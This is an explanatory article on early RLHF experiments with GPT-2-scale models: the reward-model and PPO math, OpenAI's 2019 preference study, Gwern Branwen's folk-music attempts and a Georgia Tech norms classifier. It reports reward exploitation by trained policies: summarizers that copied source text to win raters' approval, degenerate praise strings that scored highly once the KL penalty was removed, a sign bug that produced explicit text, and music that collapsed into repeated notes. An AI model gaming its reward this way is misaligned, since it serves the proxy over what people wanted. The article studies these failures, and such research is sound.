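# Academic RLHF experiments on GPT-2-scale models before LLaMA

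## How a language model is trained on preferences, and which models outsiders had

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Raters compare samples of text, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce text that the second network scores highly. The method became famous in late 2022, when OpenAI announced ChatGPT and said it had used RLHF to train it. By then, academics and hobbyists had been trying the method for about three years on models they could download. They started with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and later used GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, from the volunteer group EleutherAI.

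Those models were weak. They continued text, not always sensibly, and did not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Besides their results, the experiments therefore raise the methodological question of what researchers can learn about the safety of RLHF from a model that only continues text.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

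P(text) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. A model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. It produces likely continuations, but EleutherAI warns in its GPT-J documentation that the most likely next token is often not the one that makes the text accurate.

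### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF adds three steps: collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model against the reward model.

In the first step, the model writes two or more continuations of the same prompt and a rater picks the best. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the OpenAI experiment that much of the later work copied, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

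The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a continuation y. To learn from comparisons, it needs some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one text depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

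From this, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Write y_c for the text the rater chose and y_r for the one the rater rejected:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

If the two texts score equally, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.69. If the text the rater chose scores 2 points higher, the formula gives that choice an 88% chance, and the loss falls to 0.13. If the rejected text scores 2 points higher, the loss rises to 2.13. Minimizing the average loss over thousands of comparisons pushes the scores into an order that fits the raters' choices as well as one score per text can.

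Only the differences between scores affect the predicted preferences, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predictions. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs. They also asked raters to choose among four texts instead of two. The predicted probability that a rater chooses a text is e^r, where r is that text's score, divided by the sum of e^r over all four texts. With two texts, this formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

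A reward model predicts how raters would judge a piece of text, based on their judgments of the text they saw. Its scores may be unreliable on very different text, and training a language model to maximize those scores is likely to produce such text. Reward exploitation occurs when the language model earns a high score in a way the designer did not want.

### Training the policy

In the third step the language model becomes a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions. Here the actions are tokens. The policy π begins as an exact copy of the starting model, and a second copy ρ, the reference model, stays frozen. The policy does not train on the reward model's score alone. It trains on

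R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The second term is the KL penalty. It compares how probable the text is under the policy with how probable it was under the reference model, and β sets the price of the difference. Suppose β is 0.1. A continuation that the policy has made 20 times as likely as before costs 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3 points of reward. One that it has made a million times as likely costs 1.4. (Text that has become less likely earns a small bonus, but averaged over what the policy actually writes, the term is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, which is never negative.)

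Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, raters judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The fluency of the result therefore comes from the reference model and can't be much better than that model's own, which matters a good deal when the model is weak. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has an exact formula, which researchers later used to explain what the penalty does.

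Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the scores to update the model. The policy generates a batch of continuations, and each receives a reward R. A value function estimates the expected reward from the text so far. PPO makes the chosen tokens more probable when the result exceeds this estimate and less probable when it falls short. After a few updates, PPO discards the batch and samples a new one.

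The "proximal" part is a limit on each round. Let w be a token's probability now divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and let A, the advantage, be the amount by which the result beat the estimate. PPO maximizes

min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds w inside the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a good token gains nothing more once it is 20% likelier than at sampling time. This is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, but it does a different job. Clipping restrains a single round and then starts afresh from wherever the policy has got to, so over thousands of rounds the policy could still wander anywhere. Only the KL penalty refers back to the starting model.

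PPO trains the policy on its own outputs rather than on correct answers, so it can strengthen only what the policy already writes at least occasionally. This is one way to understand Lambert's remark that effective RLHF needs a strong starting point. If GPT-2 never produces a careful answer to a medical question, PPO cannot reward it for one.

### Human and simulated rewards

Many of the experiments called RLHF used no human raters. Raters cost money and take time, and an existing classifier can replace them. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues trained a network to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews and used its confidence that a text was positive as the reward.

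A simulated reward of this kind can be used at two points in the pipeline. The experimenter can use the classifier's score directly as the reward for PPO, without training a reward model. Or the experimenter can use the classifier in place of a human rater, always labeling the higher-scoring text in a pair as preferred, and train a reward model on those labels. The second method is more informative about RLHF because the experimenter knows the true reward and can measure how far the learned one departs from it.

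With a simulated reward, no person is there to object to bad output. A human rater who reads "great great great wonderful" will probably notice that something has gone wrong, while a sentiment classifier may give it full marks. Classifiers are inexpensive tools for studying optimization and for provoking reward exploitation on purpose, but they provide no evidence about whether the method captures what people want.

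### Instruction following and judgeable output

Instruction following means treating a prompt as a request. Lambert's example is the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the internet. A model with instruction training gives the answer, Paris. Lambert holds that most of the RLHF pipeline, from collecting preferences onward, cannot work without some of this ability. That is right for assistants but too strong for the early experiments, which often avoided the need for instruction following by choosing tasks that only required the model to continue a text.

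The more useful test for those experiments is whether a model produces text good enough for a rater to say which of two samples better shows the property under study. For example, given the opening "I saw the film last night and", one sample might continue "laughed until the credits" and the other "fell asleep twice". Anyone can say which is more positive. But given the question "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?", one sample might read "Is it safe to mix bleach and vinegar?" and the other "Posted by admin, 3 March". A rater asked to pick the more honest answer would have no basis for choosing, because neither sample is honest or dishonest.

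How reliably people can judge a model's output depends on both the model and the property being judged. Sentiment and summary quality were among the easier properties that anyone tried, but when Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four samples themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their hired raters agreed with them on 38% of the sentiment comparisons.

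A classifier and a model that writes passable sentences may be enough to study some safety questions, such as whether hard optimization of an imperfect score ruins the output and how large a KL penalty is needed to prevent it. That setup is less suited to testing whether training on approval teaches a model to mislead its raters, because the experimenter must be able to tell a misleading answer from a merely bad one.

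### The models that outsiders could download

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the larger versions, partly because it feared people would use them to generate fake news. It then released the model in stages to test a cautious approach to publication. The largest version followed on 5 November 2019, going by the date of Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

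Training a model takes far more memory than running it because, as Hugging Face's *GPT-J* documentation explains, the common optimizer Adam keeps four numbers for every parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient, and two running averages. At four bytes each, these take up 16 bytes per parameter. The last column of the table shows the resulting total for each model.

| Model | Weights available | Parameters | Memory to train |
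|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | 124 million | 2 GB |
| GPT-2 medium | May 2019 | 355 million | 6 GB |
| GPT-2 large | August 2019 | 774 million | 12 GB |
| GPT-2 XL | November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 25 GB |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 97 GB |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 330 GB |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | 110 GB to 1 TB |

These figures are rough minimums for ordinary fine-tuning. They exclude memory for the text being processed, and RLHF with PPO also needs memory for the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Engineers can reduce memory use, but the table still reflects real differences between the models. One good graphics card could train the smaller versions of GPT-2. GPT-J could run on a single 16 GB card, but fine-tuning it took more memory. Yifei Li, who converted its weights for GPUs, reported in Hugging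 Face's *gpt-j-6B / README.md* using eight 32 GB cards. EleutherAI said GPT-NeoX needed at least two GPUs with about 45 GB between them to generate text, and "significantly more for training".

Outsiders needed a sponsor to train such a model from scratch. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to build an open replica of GPT-3, and it relied on donated machines. GPT-J took about five weeks to train on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021). EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX on 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs supplied by the cloud company CoreWeave. A few other models had public weights, including EleutherAI's GPT-Neo at 2.7 billion parameters and Meta's FairSeq models at up to 13 billion.

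OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 with up to 175 billion parameters, but outsiders could use it only through a paid interface that took a prompt and returned text. They could not train it with PPO, which has to adjust the parameters, because those stayed on OpenAI's servers. Even evaluating GPT-3 was expensive, and Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) skipped some comparisons with it in *GPT-NeoX-20B* because they could not afford them.

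Black and colleagues gave safety research as a main reason for releasing their model. They argued that many properties of language models appear only above a certain size, so people without access to large models cannot study them. They also thought that withholding weights did little to prevent misuse, because the companies and governments able to train such models were more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. The argument about size counts against small-model research as much as it supports open release, since an experiment on GPT-2 will miss any property that appears only at 20 billion parameters.

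The open models improved. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the largest GPT-2 scored 51%, GPT-J 70% and the largest GPT-3 about 75%. Knowledge lagged well behind fluency. On multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects, where guessing earns 25%, EleutherAI (2022) measured 29% for GPT-NeoX and 33% for the largest GPT-3, with no worked examples in the prompt. These low scores partly reflect trouble with the question format, and GPT-NeoX gained more than most models when the prompt included five solved examples. Still, a model that scores this close to guessing is a poor choice for testing whether training makes a model tell the truth.

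Meta released LLaMA to researchers under a non-commercial license in February 2023. It was still a base model, and it was expensive to train. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the 65-billion-parameter version took 2,048 A100s. But according to *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single GPU. Within weeks, groups outside the frontier labs had fine-tuned LLaMA on modest sets of instructions and answers, producing models such as Alpaca and Vicuna that behaved recognizably like ChatGPT. Outsiders who wanted to study a model that answers questions could now start from one of these.

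## 2019: OpenAI trains GPT-2 on human comparisons

In September 2019, Ziegler and seven colleagues at OpenAI published their experiment, which used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that the company had released the month before. Earlier work on learning from human comparisons had mostly used Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the post announcing the results, says the motive was to move safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". Several proposals for supervising very capable systems, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, rely on language and therefore need reward learning that works on ordinary text.

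The team chose four tasks. In two of them, GPT-2 continued an excerpt from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized either news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or Reddit posts that included the poster's own summary, labeled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers prompted GPT-2 for a summary by adding "TL;DR:" after the text.

### Collecting the comparisons

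Raters from Scale AI chose among four continuations of each prompt, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. An earlier version asked for scores from 1 to 10, which made it hard to tell good raters from bad ones. Careful raters used the scale differently from one another, scores drifted as the policy changed, and when most scores were 7s and 8s, a rater could get past the quality checks with a simple strategy.

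The researchers tried two schedules for collecting comparisons. In the simpler one, raters judged only text from the starting model, and the reward model stayed fixed while PPO trained the policy. Ziegler and colleagues call this offline data collection, although PPO still sampled new text from the policy. In the other schedule, raters kept judging fresh text as the policy changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times to keep it accurate on the text the policy was now producing. Halfway through training, raters had supplied three quarters of the comparisons planned for collection during training.

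### Holding the policy at a chosen distance

With a fixed KL penalty β, two runs that differed only in their random seed could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the researchers therefore chose the distance in advance and let β vary. They measured how far the current KL divergence was from its target, as a fraction of the target, and limited the result to 20% either way:

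e_t = clip( (KL(π_t, ρ) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

Then they adjusted the penalty:

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + K · e_t), with K = 0.1

Suppose the target is 6 and the policy has drifted to 9. The error is 0.5, which the clip cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. The clip prevents one odd batch from changing the penalty much. If the policy stays too far away, β doubles after 35 such updates. If the policy is too close to the reference model, β shrinks and the policy can move further from it.

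The target KL divergence was 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones, where nats are the units used with natural logarithms. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about e^10, or 22,000, times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Since the continuations were 24 tokens long, each token is on average about one and a half times as likely.

The controller holds the distance at a set value, but the researchers still had to decide how much change they could accept before the text got worse.

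### A simulated rater

Before using human comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues used the Amazon review classifier to train the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to write positive text. Some runs used the classifier's score directly as the reward, and others used a reward model trained on a limited number of the classifier's choices.

With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the learned reward model worked nearly as well as direct access to the score, and sometimes better early in training. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could also estimate the best score any policy could reach at a given distance from the reference model. PPO was still well short of that score after two million continuations, the length of their main runs, but longer training closed most of the gap.

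### Style needed few comparisons

The style tasks needed only 5,000 human comparisons. The researchers generated continuations for 1,024 book excerpts and took the majority vote of three raters on each. Raters preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Neither using 20,000 comparisons nor collecting them during training clearly improved the results.

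In one prompt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. The original model continued with "Hello, can I help you?" In a continuation from the tuned model, the constable stands up and smiles, obviously pleased to see them. Both continuations are passable fiction, and a rater can easily tell which is happier.

Raters also preferred the policy trained on human comparisons to the one trained on comparisons simulated by the Amazon classifier, in 77% of cases. The samples suggest this is because the classifier had learned what praise looks like in product reviews, and the policy trained on it wrote similar praise into fiction. In a scene where a woman rises to face a man named Gunnar, one of that policy's continuations has a character exclaim, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it."

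As Ziegler and colleagues point out, the raters who scored the final models came from the same pool as those who trained them, so all of these percentages measure how well the policy fits those people's choices. This problem mattered a lot for summaries but hardly matters for cheerfulness, since anyone can read the samples and check whether they are cheerful.

### The summarizers learned to copy

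For summarization, the researchers collected up to 60,000 comparisons during training. The raters were very happy with the result. The table shows the share of articles on which they preferred the model trained on 60,000 comparisons to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
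| Imitation first, then 60,000 comparisons | 80% | 74% |
| Comparisons collected only before training | 64% | 65% |
| The human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for the Reddit comparison between the two schedules. Some of these results are noisy. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 30,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 60,000, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the runs.

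The trained GPT-2's summaries beat human ones 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post, which was suspicious. The researchers examined its summaries and found that it was mostly copying. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The model had no special mechanism for copying, and PPO had produced the behavior from the raters' choices alone.

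The fine-tuned model copied selectively. Its summaries of Reddit posts began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with something like "hi" or "ok". Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers". However, the original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the reward model may have learned only to reward copying.

The advantage of copying is that a sentence lifted from an article usually represents the article accurately. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model on each dataset and counted how many made only claims the source supported. The sentence counts below come from figures OpenAI published with the announcement.

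| Model | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| Comparisons only | 71% | 98% | 26/30 | 29/30 |
| Imitation only | 3% | 16% | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| Imitation, then comparisons | 6% | 30% | 11/30 | 20/30 |

With only thirty summaries, the difference between 19 and 20 could be chance, but the copying model's lead is far too large for that. The other models paraphrased badly, swapping names or joining parts of different sentences into false statements. A more capable model could have paraphrased accurately, but this GPT-2 was accurate almost only when it copied.

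The first explanation for the copying lies in the instructions, which told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The original model copied occasionally, and because the copied summaries were accurate, raters chose them and PPO made them more common. On this account, the raters followed their instructions, and the researchers forgot to ask for something they wanted.

The second explanation is that raters who wanted to work quickly had found a rule, "if the summary copies, then select it." Checking whether a sentence appears in the article is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is fair. The researchers inferred that raters used this rule because they preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. Accuracy can't explain that preference if the human summaries were accurate too. The researchers thought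 the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

OpenAI's next summarization experiment makes this second explanation harder to assess. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired and trained raters much more carefully, but these raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human summary. The researchers checked and generally agreed with them. The 2019 news result may therefore reflect poor human summaries more than lazy rating. On Reddit posts, the 2020 raters gave simple copying low ratings, so the 97% from 2019 is better evidence of a shortcut. That evidence is still imperfect because some Reddit users write terrible summaries, such as "Emma music gud yes very love magic" in the 2019 samples, and Stiennon and colleagues filtered the dataset before using it.

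Both explanations are probably partly true, and the safety lesson is the same either way. The policy learned what raters rewarded, including whatever they did to save time. The training metrics didn't show this, because a reward model that has learned a shortcut predicts the raters' choices very well. The researchers noticed because they could read the summaries and see that the sentences were copied. They might have missed a subtler shortcut in a model that wrote better than its raters.

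### How far the raters agreed with the researchers

The agreement figures bear on the second explanation, but Ziegler and colleagues give them in two versions that conflict. In the main text, the researchers agreed with the raters on 38% of the sentiment questions and 46% of the Reddit ones. In the appendix, those same two numbers describe how often the raters agreed with one another:

| Who agreed | Sentiment | Reddit posts |
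|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the version from the main text, but the appendix is more likely to be right because of its error margins. Two researchers answered 100 questions per task, which gives a margin of about 5 points. A margin of 2 points requires several hundred questions, and only the raters could have answered that many of the same questions.

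If the appendix is right, raters erred in different ways on the two tasks. On sentiment, they agreed with the researchers at least as often as with one another, which is consistent with trying to do the task and making random mistakes. On Reddit summaries, they agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, which is consistent with a shared shortcut. The margins of error are wide, so this is only a hint. All these questions also used text from the original model, before PPO had made copying common.

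Collecting comparisons during training made bad rating harder to catch. According to OpenAI, Scale typically had to return answers within about 30 minutes, and by the time it identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. Scale also mixed in test questions with known answers. These used text from the original model, so they became distinguishable from ordinary questions as the policy changed. A rater could in principle have been careful only on the tests, but Ziegler and colleagues don't report whether anyone did this.

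The GPT-2 researchers planned to collect future comparisons in large batches between rounds of training. Stiennon and colleagues did this, gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because raters chose between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement. Their models copied less, but better rating was not the only reason, since the models were also larger and had first been trained on human summaries.

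### What happened without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues showed what the KL penalty was for by removing it and training a policy on the Amazon classifier's score alone. The policy produced the same string for every published prompt, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier assigned this text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

This is close to the simplest form of reward exploitation. PPO found a string unlike any review the classifier had seen, so the classifier's score for it was meaningless.

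The researchers also tried replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many tokens. The output varied a little more but was still gibberish, with phrases like "Love this ride instantly" appearing in response to unrelated prompts. Lack of variety was therefore only part of the problem. The policy also had to stay close to ordinary English, and only the KL penalty contained information about ordinary English.

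### The reversed sign

The project's most famous result came from a bug that someone introduced while reorganizing the code. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, so PPO trained the policy to write what the reward model scored lowest. Reversing the reward alone would normally produce nonsense, which the researchers would notice quickly, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty.

OpenAI never published the faulty code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* (2024), a video script by Jai and Writer, offers a plausible reconstruction in which the error acted twice on the penalty. Reversing the whole penalized reward gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which pays the policy for moving away from normal text and would soon lead to gibberish. If the penalty's own sign is reversed as well, the two reversals cancel for that term and the result is

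−r − β log(π/ρ)

Training now rewarded the policy for writing text that raters would score as badly as possible, while keeping it close to fluent English. Raters on the cheerfulness task were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, whatever its mood, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

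In this case the raters gave the right answers and the reward model learned them. That made the outcome worse, because an accurate model of what people object to is what an optimizer needs to produce objectionable text. The KL penalty also worked, so the output was readable and, in the researchers' words, "maximally bad". Without the penalty, the policy would have written harmless nonsense, as it did in the test that omitted it.

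The paper describes the episode in a single paragraph, without samples or measurements, so it shows only that a small coding mistake can turn a system for learning human preferences into one that works against them, and that the ordinary safeguards may not help. A weak model was enough to show this because the failure required only fluent text that anyone could recognize as bad. The raters could have seen the problem hours before the researchers woke up, but they had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories that any worker can pull to stop the production line.

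### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published some of the human comparisons, code for training reward models and policies, and a few trained models. According to the documentation in OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences*, the team had tested the code only with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, on machines with eight Nvidia V100 graphics cards. Hugging Face, in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), needed the more expensive 32 GB version of those cards to run the code.

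The released model was about a sixth the size of the one in the main experiments, but the published comparisons were of text from the larger model, so an outsider who used them would be training a small policy on judgments of a more capable model's text. The code also covered only the simpler schedule, in which raters finish their comparisons before PPO begins, and it included no tools for collecting new comparisons. The release was enough to repeat the style tasks, but anyone who wanted to study how raters' habits pass into a model during training had to recruit raters and build the rest of the system.

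## 2019 to 2020: the first attempts outside OpenAI

In late 2019 the independent writer Gwern Branwen began adapting OpenAI's released code to folk music and poetry. He had already trained GPT-2 to write both, but its output would start well and then become repetitive or incoherent. Branwen explains in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* that next-token prediction does not take the whole piece into account. A reward model scores the whole piece, so he hoped that training with one would correct these faults.

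After three months he gave up. Around the same time, a group with members at the Georgia Institute of Technology trained GPT-2 to write less about people behaving badly, which at least partly worked.

### Folk tunes on two consumer graphics cards

Branwen's tunes were in ABC notation, which represents melodies as plain text, so a language model can write them token by token, just as it writes English. Letters stand for notes, a vertical bar separates measures, and a digit after a note multiplies its length. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) gives the example of G2, which is a quarter-note G in a tune whose default note is an eighth note.

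Branwen started from the smallest GPT-2, which he had trained on Irish folk music. OpenAI's code was written for short continuations of book excerpts and a machine with eight data-center graphics cards. He wanted to generate whole tunes and had two gaming cards, so he changed most of the settings.

| Setting | OpenAI's code for descriptive fiction | Branwen's music runs |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards | 8 V100 | 2 GTX 1080 Ti |
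| Prompt | 64 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Generated text | 24 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Samples per comparison | 4 | 2 |
| Samples per PPO batch | 512 | 18 |
| Starting KL coefficient β | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Target KL divergence | 6 nats | 25 nats |

Limited memory kept the batch small. PPO uses each batch to estimate which way to change the policy, and, other things equal, an estimate from 18 samples is about five times as noisy as one from 512.

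He weakened the KL penalty because the original setting seemed to keep the policy from exploring. The original limit of 6 nats over 24 tokens allowed 0.25 nats per token, while his limit of 25 nats over 256 tokens allowed about 0.1. The policy could therefore move further from the reference model over a whole tune, but less per token.

### The rule about periods

The bug that frustrated Branwen most came from a rule about periods in OpenAI's style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues cut each continuation at a period between its 16th and 24th tokens so that raters could compare passages that ended naturally. During PPO, any continuation without a period in that range got a fixed reward of −1, regardless of the reward model's score. They called the rule a crude approximation to the end of a sentence, but good enough to make the raters' job easier.

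ABC notation doesn't require periods, and most tunes have none, so every sample Branwen's policy wrote earned −1, whether it was a decent reel or one repeated note. The value function soon predicted −1 for everything, so no sample did better or worse than expected. Only the KL penalty still differed between samples, and it pulled the policy back to its starting point. More ratings would not have helped, because PPO never received the reward model's scores.

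Branwen had missed the problem in his earlier poetry runs. With music, he couldn't understand why the reward model was so badly wrong until he reread the OpenAI paper. He fixed the problem by changing one line of code. If he hadn't found it, his project would have seemed to show that preference training can't work on music. He concluded that shortcuts of this kind belong in the program that prepares samples for raters, where they can't interfere with training.

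### Forty hours of listening

Branwen wrote his own script to collect ratings. It converted tunes to audio, played about ten seconds each of two tunes, and waited for him to press a key. He managed about 200 ratings in an hour before he needed a break. He tried doing other things while he listened, but even reading made him forget the first tune before the second had finished.

He ended up with 7,429 hand-rated pairs from more than 40 hours of listening. That count is a little high because he entered each tie as two ratings, one for each tune.

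The script also rated some pairs without Branwen. A tune lost automatically if it would not convert to audio or contained a pattern from his handwritten list of known failures. These automatic ratings brought the total to 25,508, so about 71% of the reward model's training data came from the script. Branwen later regretted using them. Broken tunes made up most of the data by the end, and the reward model may have learned to recognize bad notation instead of good music.

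### Collapse into single notes

Branwen ran about 23 rounds. In each, he retrained the reward model on all the ratings so far, trained the policy against it with PPO, and rated some of the new samples. The policy kept collapsing. One late sample, titled "CreamPot", opens with a G and then repeats the same C to the end. Others repeat a single bar.

Branwen had set out to fix this repetition, and he had expected a reward model to catch it easily. But the reward model was a small GPT-2, and it seemed unable to learn the general rule that exact repetition is bad. It learned to penalize the particular repetitions that Branwen had rated, and PPO training then produced a different one.

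The reward for a tune doesn't depend on what else the policy has written, so if one string always gets a high score, PPO can keep the reward high by training the policy to write only that string. A run that took up to a day therefore gave Branwen roughly one new failure to rate. There was some progress. Early runs collapsed within about 3,000 steps, while some later ones lasted 9,000, and the failures became more elaborate. He suggested dropping PPO and using the reward model's gradients to revise many random tunes at once, which might find many failures, but he did not try it.

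Ziegler and colleagues had reported no such trouble while the KL penalty was in place, so Branwen strengthened his. The policy then stayed stable for a long time before collapsing suddenly. One possible reason is that GPT-2 is prone to repetition. Once a tune has repeated a bar several times, the reference model also assigns a high probability to another repeat, so the penalty for each further repeat is small. Small models exploited their rewards in other ways too, but this exploit required very little change from the starting model's behavior.

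### The blind test

For the final test, Branwen stopped a run at about 7,000 steps, shortly before he expected it to collapse. He then compared its tunes with the starting model's, listening to 20 seconds of each without knowing which was which. He preferred the trained model's tune in 93 of 210 pairs, or 44% (his write-up gives 46%).

If the two models were equally good, a result at least this far from an even split would occur about one time in ten, so the test doesn't show that training made the music worse. It does make a large improvement very unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 51%. Branwen also used different sampling settings for the two models, which could have affected quality too.

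The same person supplied all the hand ratings and judged the results, which made the test easier in one respect, since the policy only had to suit one man's taste. Disagreement between raters, which was a problem in OpenAI's experiment, therefore can't explain the failure. Inconsistency in his own ratings might, but he had no measure of it because he paired the tunes to avoid hearing the same one repeatedly.

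### Why unrelated pairs teach less

Branwen later thought the reward model had never learned well enough, partly because of the pairs he chose. He had compared complete, unrelated tunes, while OpenAI's raters compared continuations of the same excerpt.

To see why this matters, suppose that a listener's liking for a tune is the sum of two parts, a for the opening and b for everything after it. When the listener compares two unrelated tunes, the choice depends on

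(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

If both tunes have the same opening, a₁ equals a₂ and the choice depends only on b₁ − b₂. Suppose the standard deviation of quality is three times as large for openings as for continuations. In unrelated pairs, openings then account for 90% of the variance in the gap between tunes, and only the other 10% helps show what makes a good continuation. Branwen compared using a shared opening to studying identical twins, which takes far fewer subjects than studying strangers because twins already have so much in common. He thought this could reduce the data needed by orders of magnitude.

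One drawback of the method is that if the two tunes in every pair share an opening, the ratings contain no information about which openings are good. OpenAI could ignore this because its openings came from a book, but Branwen wanted the model to write tunes from scratch. He later proposed starting each tune with a passage of real music and shortening that passage as training went on, so that the model would gradually come to write the whole piece.

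He never tested any of this, so the diagnosis is still a guess. He also suspected that he had too few ratings, since OpenAI had used as many as 60,000 for summaries. The two explanations are hard to separate, because less informative ratings can increase the number needed. He thought a subtle task like music might need millions, and estimated that a million ratings would take one person more than 8,333 hours and cost over $83,000 in 2020.

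### Why he dropped poetry

Branwen had begun with poetry but abandoned it after a few rounds. Much of his training text was modern verse without rhyme or meter, so he had to judge the samples mainly on whether they made sense, which was slow. Even one of the samples he liked contains the lines "and when the house of cheese turns brown / the house turns red".

The poems also failed in different ways, and recognizing the faults usually required some knowledge of the world. A reward model can, at least in principle, learn that a long run of identical notes is bad, because many tunes share that fault. But if one poem fails because houses aren't made of cheese and the next because a captain waits for men who have already left, a small model has little common pattern to learn from the ratings. Branwen noted that even OpenAI had chosen tasks such as descriptiveness and avoided asking GPT-2 to make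 true statements about the world.

### A classifier trained on a children's comic

The Georgia Tech project took its reward from an existing classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has run for decades in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each panel is already labeled as proper or improper behavior.

Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues collected 1,387 sentences from *Goofus and Gallant* strips published between 1995 and 2017 for *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019). They replaced the characters' names with pronouns so that a classifier couldn't rely on the names, then trained several classifiers on half the sentences to predict whether the comic presented the behavior as good or bad. The best classifier used BERT, a language model designed for analyzing text, and labeled 90.8% of the other half correctly.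 Twenty people given the same task averaged 81.8%.

The researchers tested whether that idea applied to other stories by trying the classifier on plot outlines from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for writers, and on fans' plot summaries of science fiction. A typical bad act in *Plotto* is forging a friend's name to escape debt, and a typical good one is trying to clear a friend accused of a crime.

| Test sentences | Trained on the comic only | With extra training on similar sentences |
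|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 74% | 84% |
| Science fiction | 65% | 87% |

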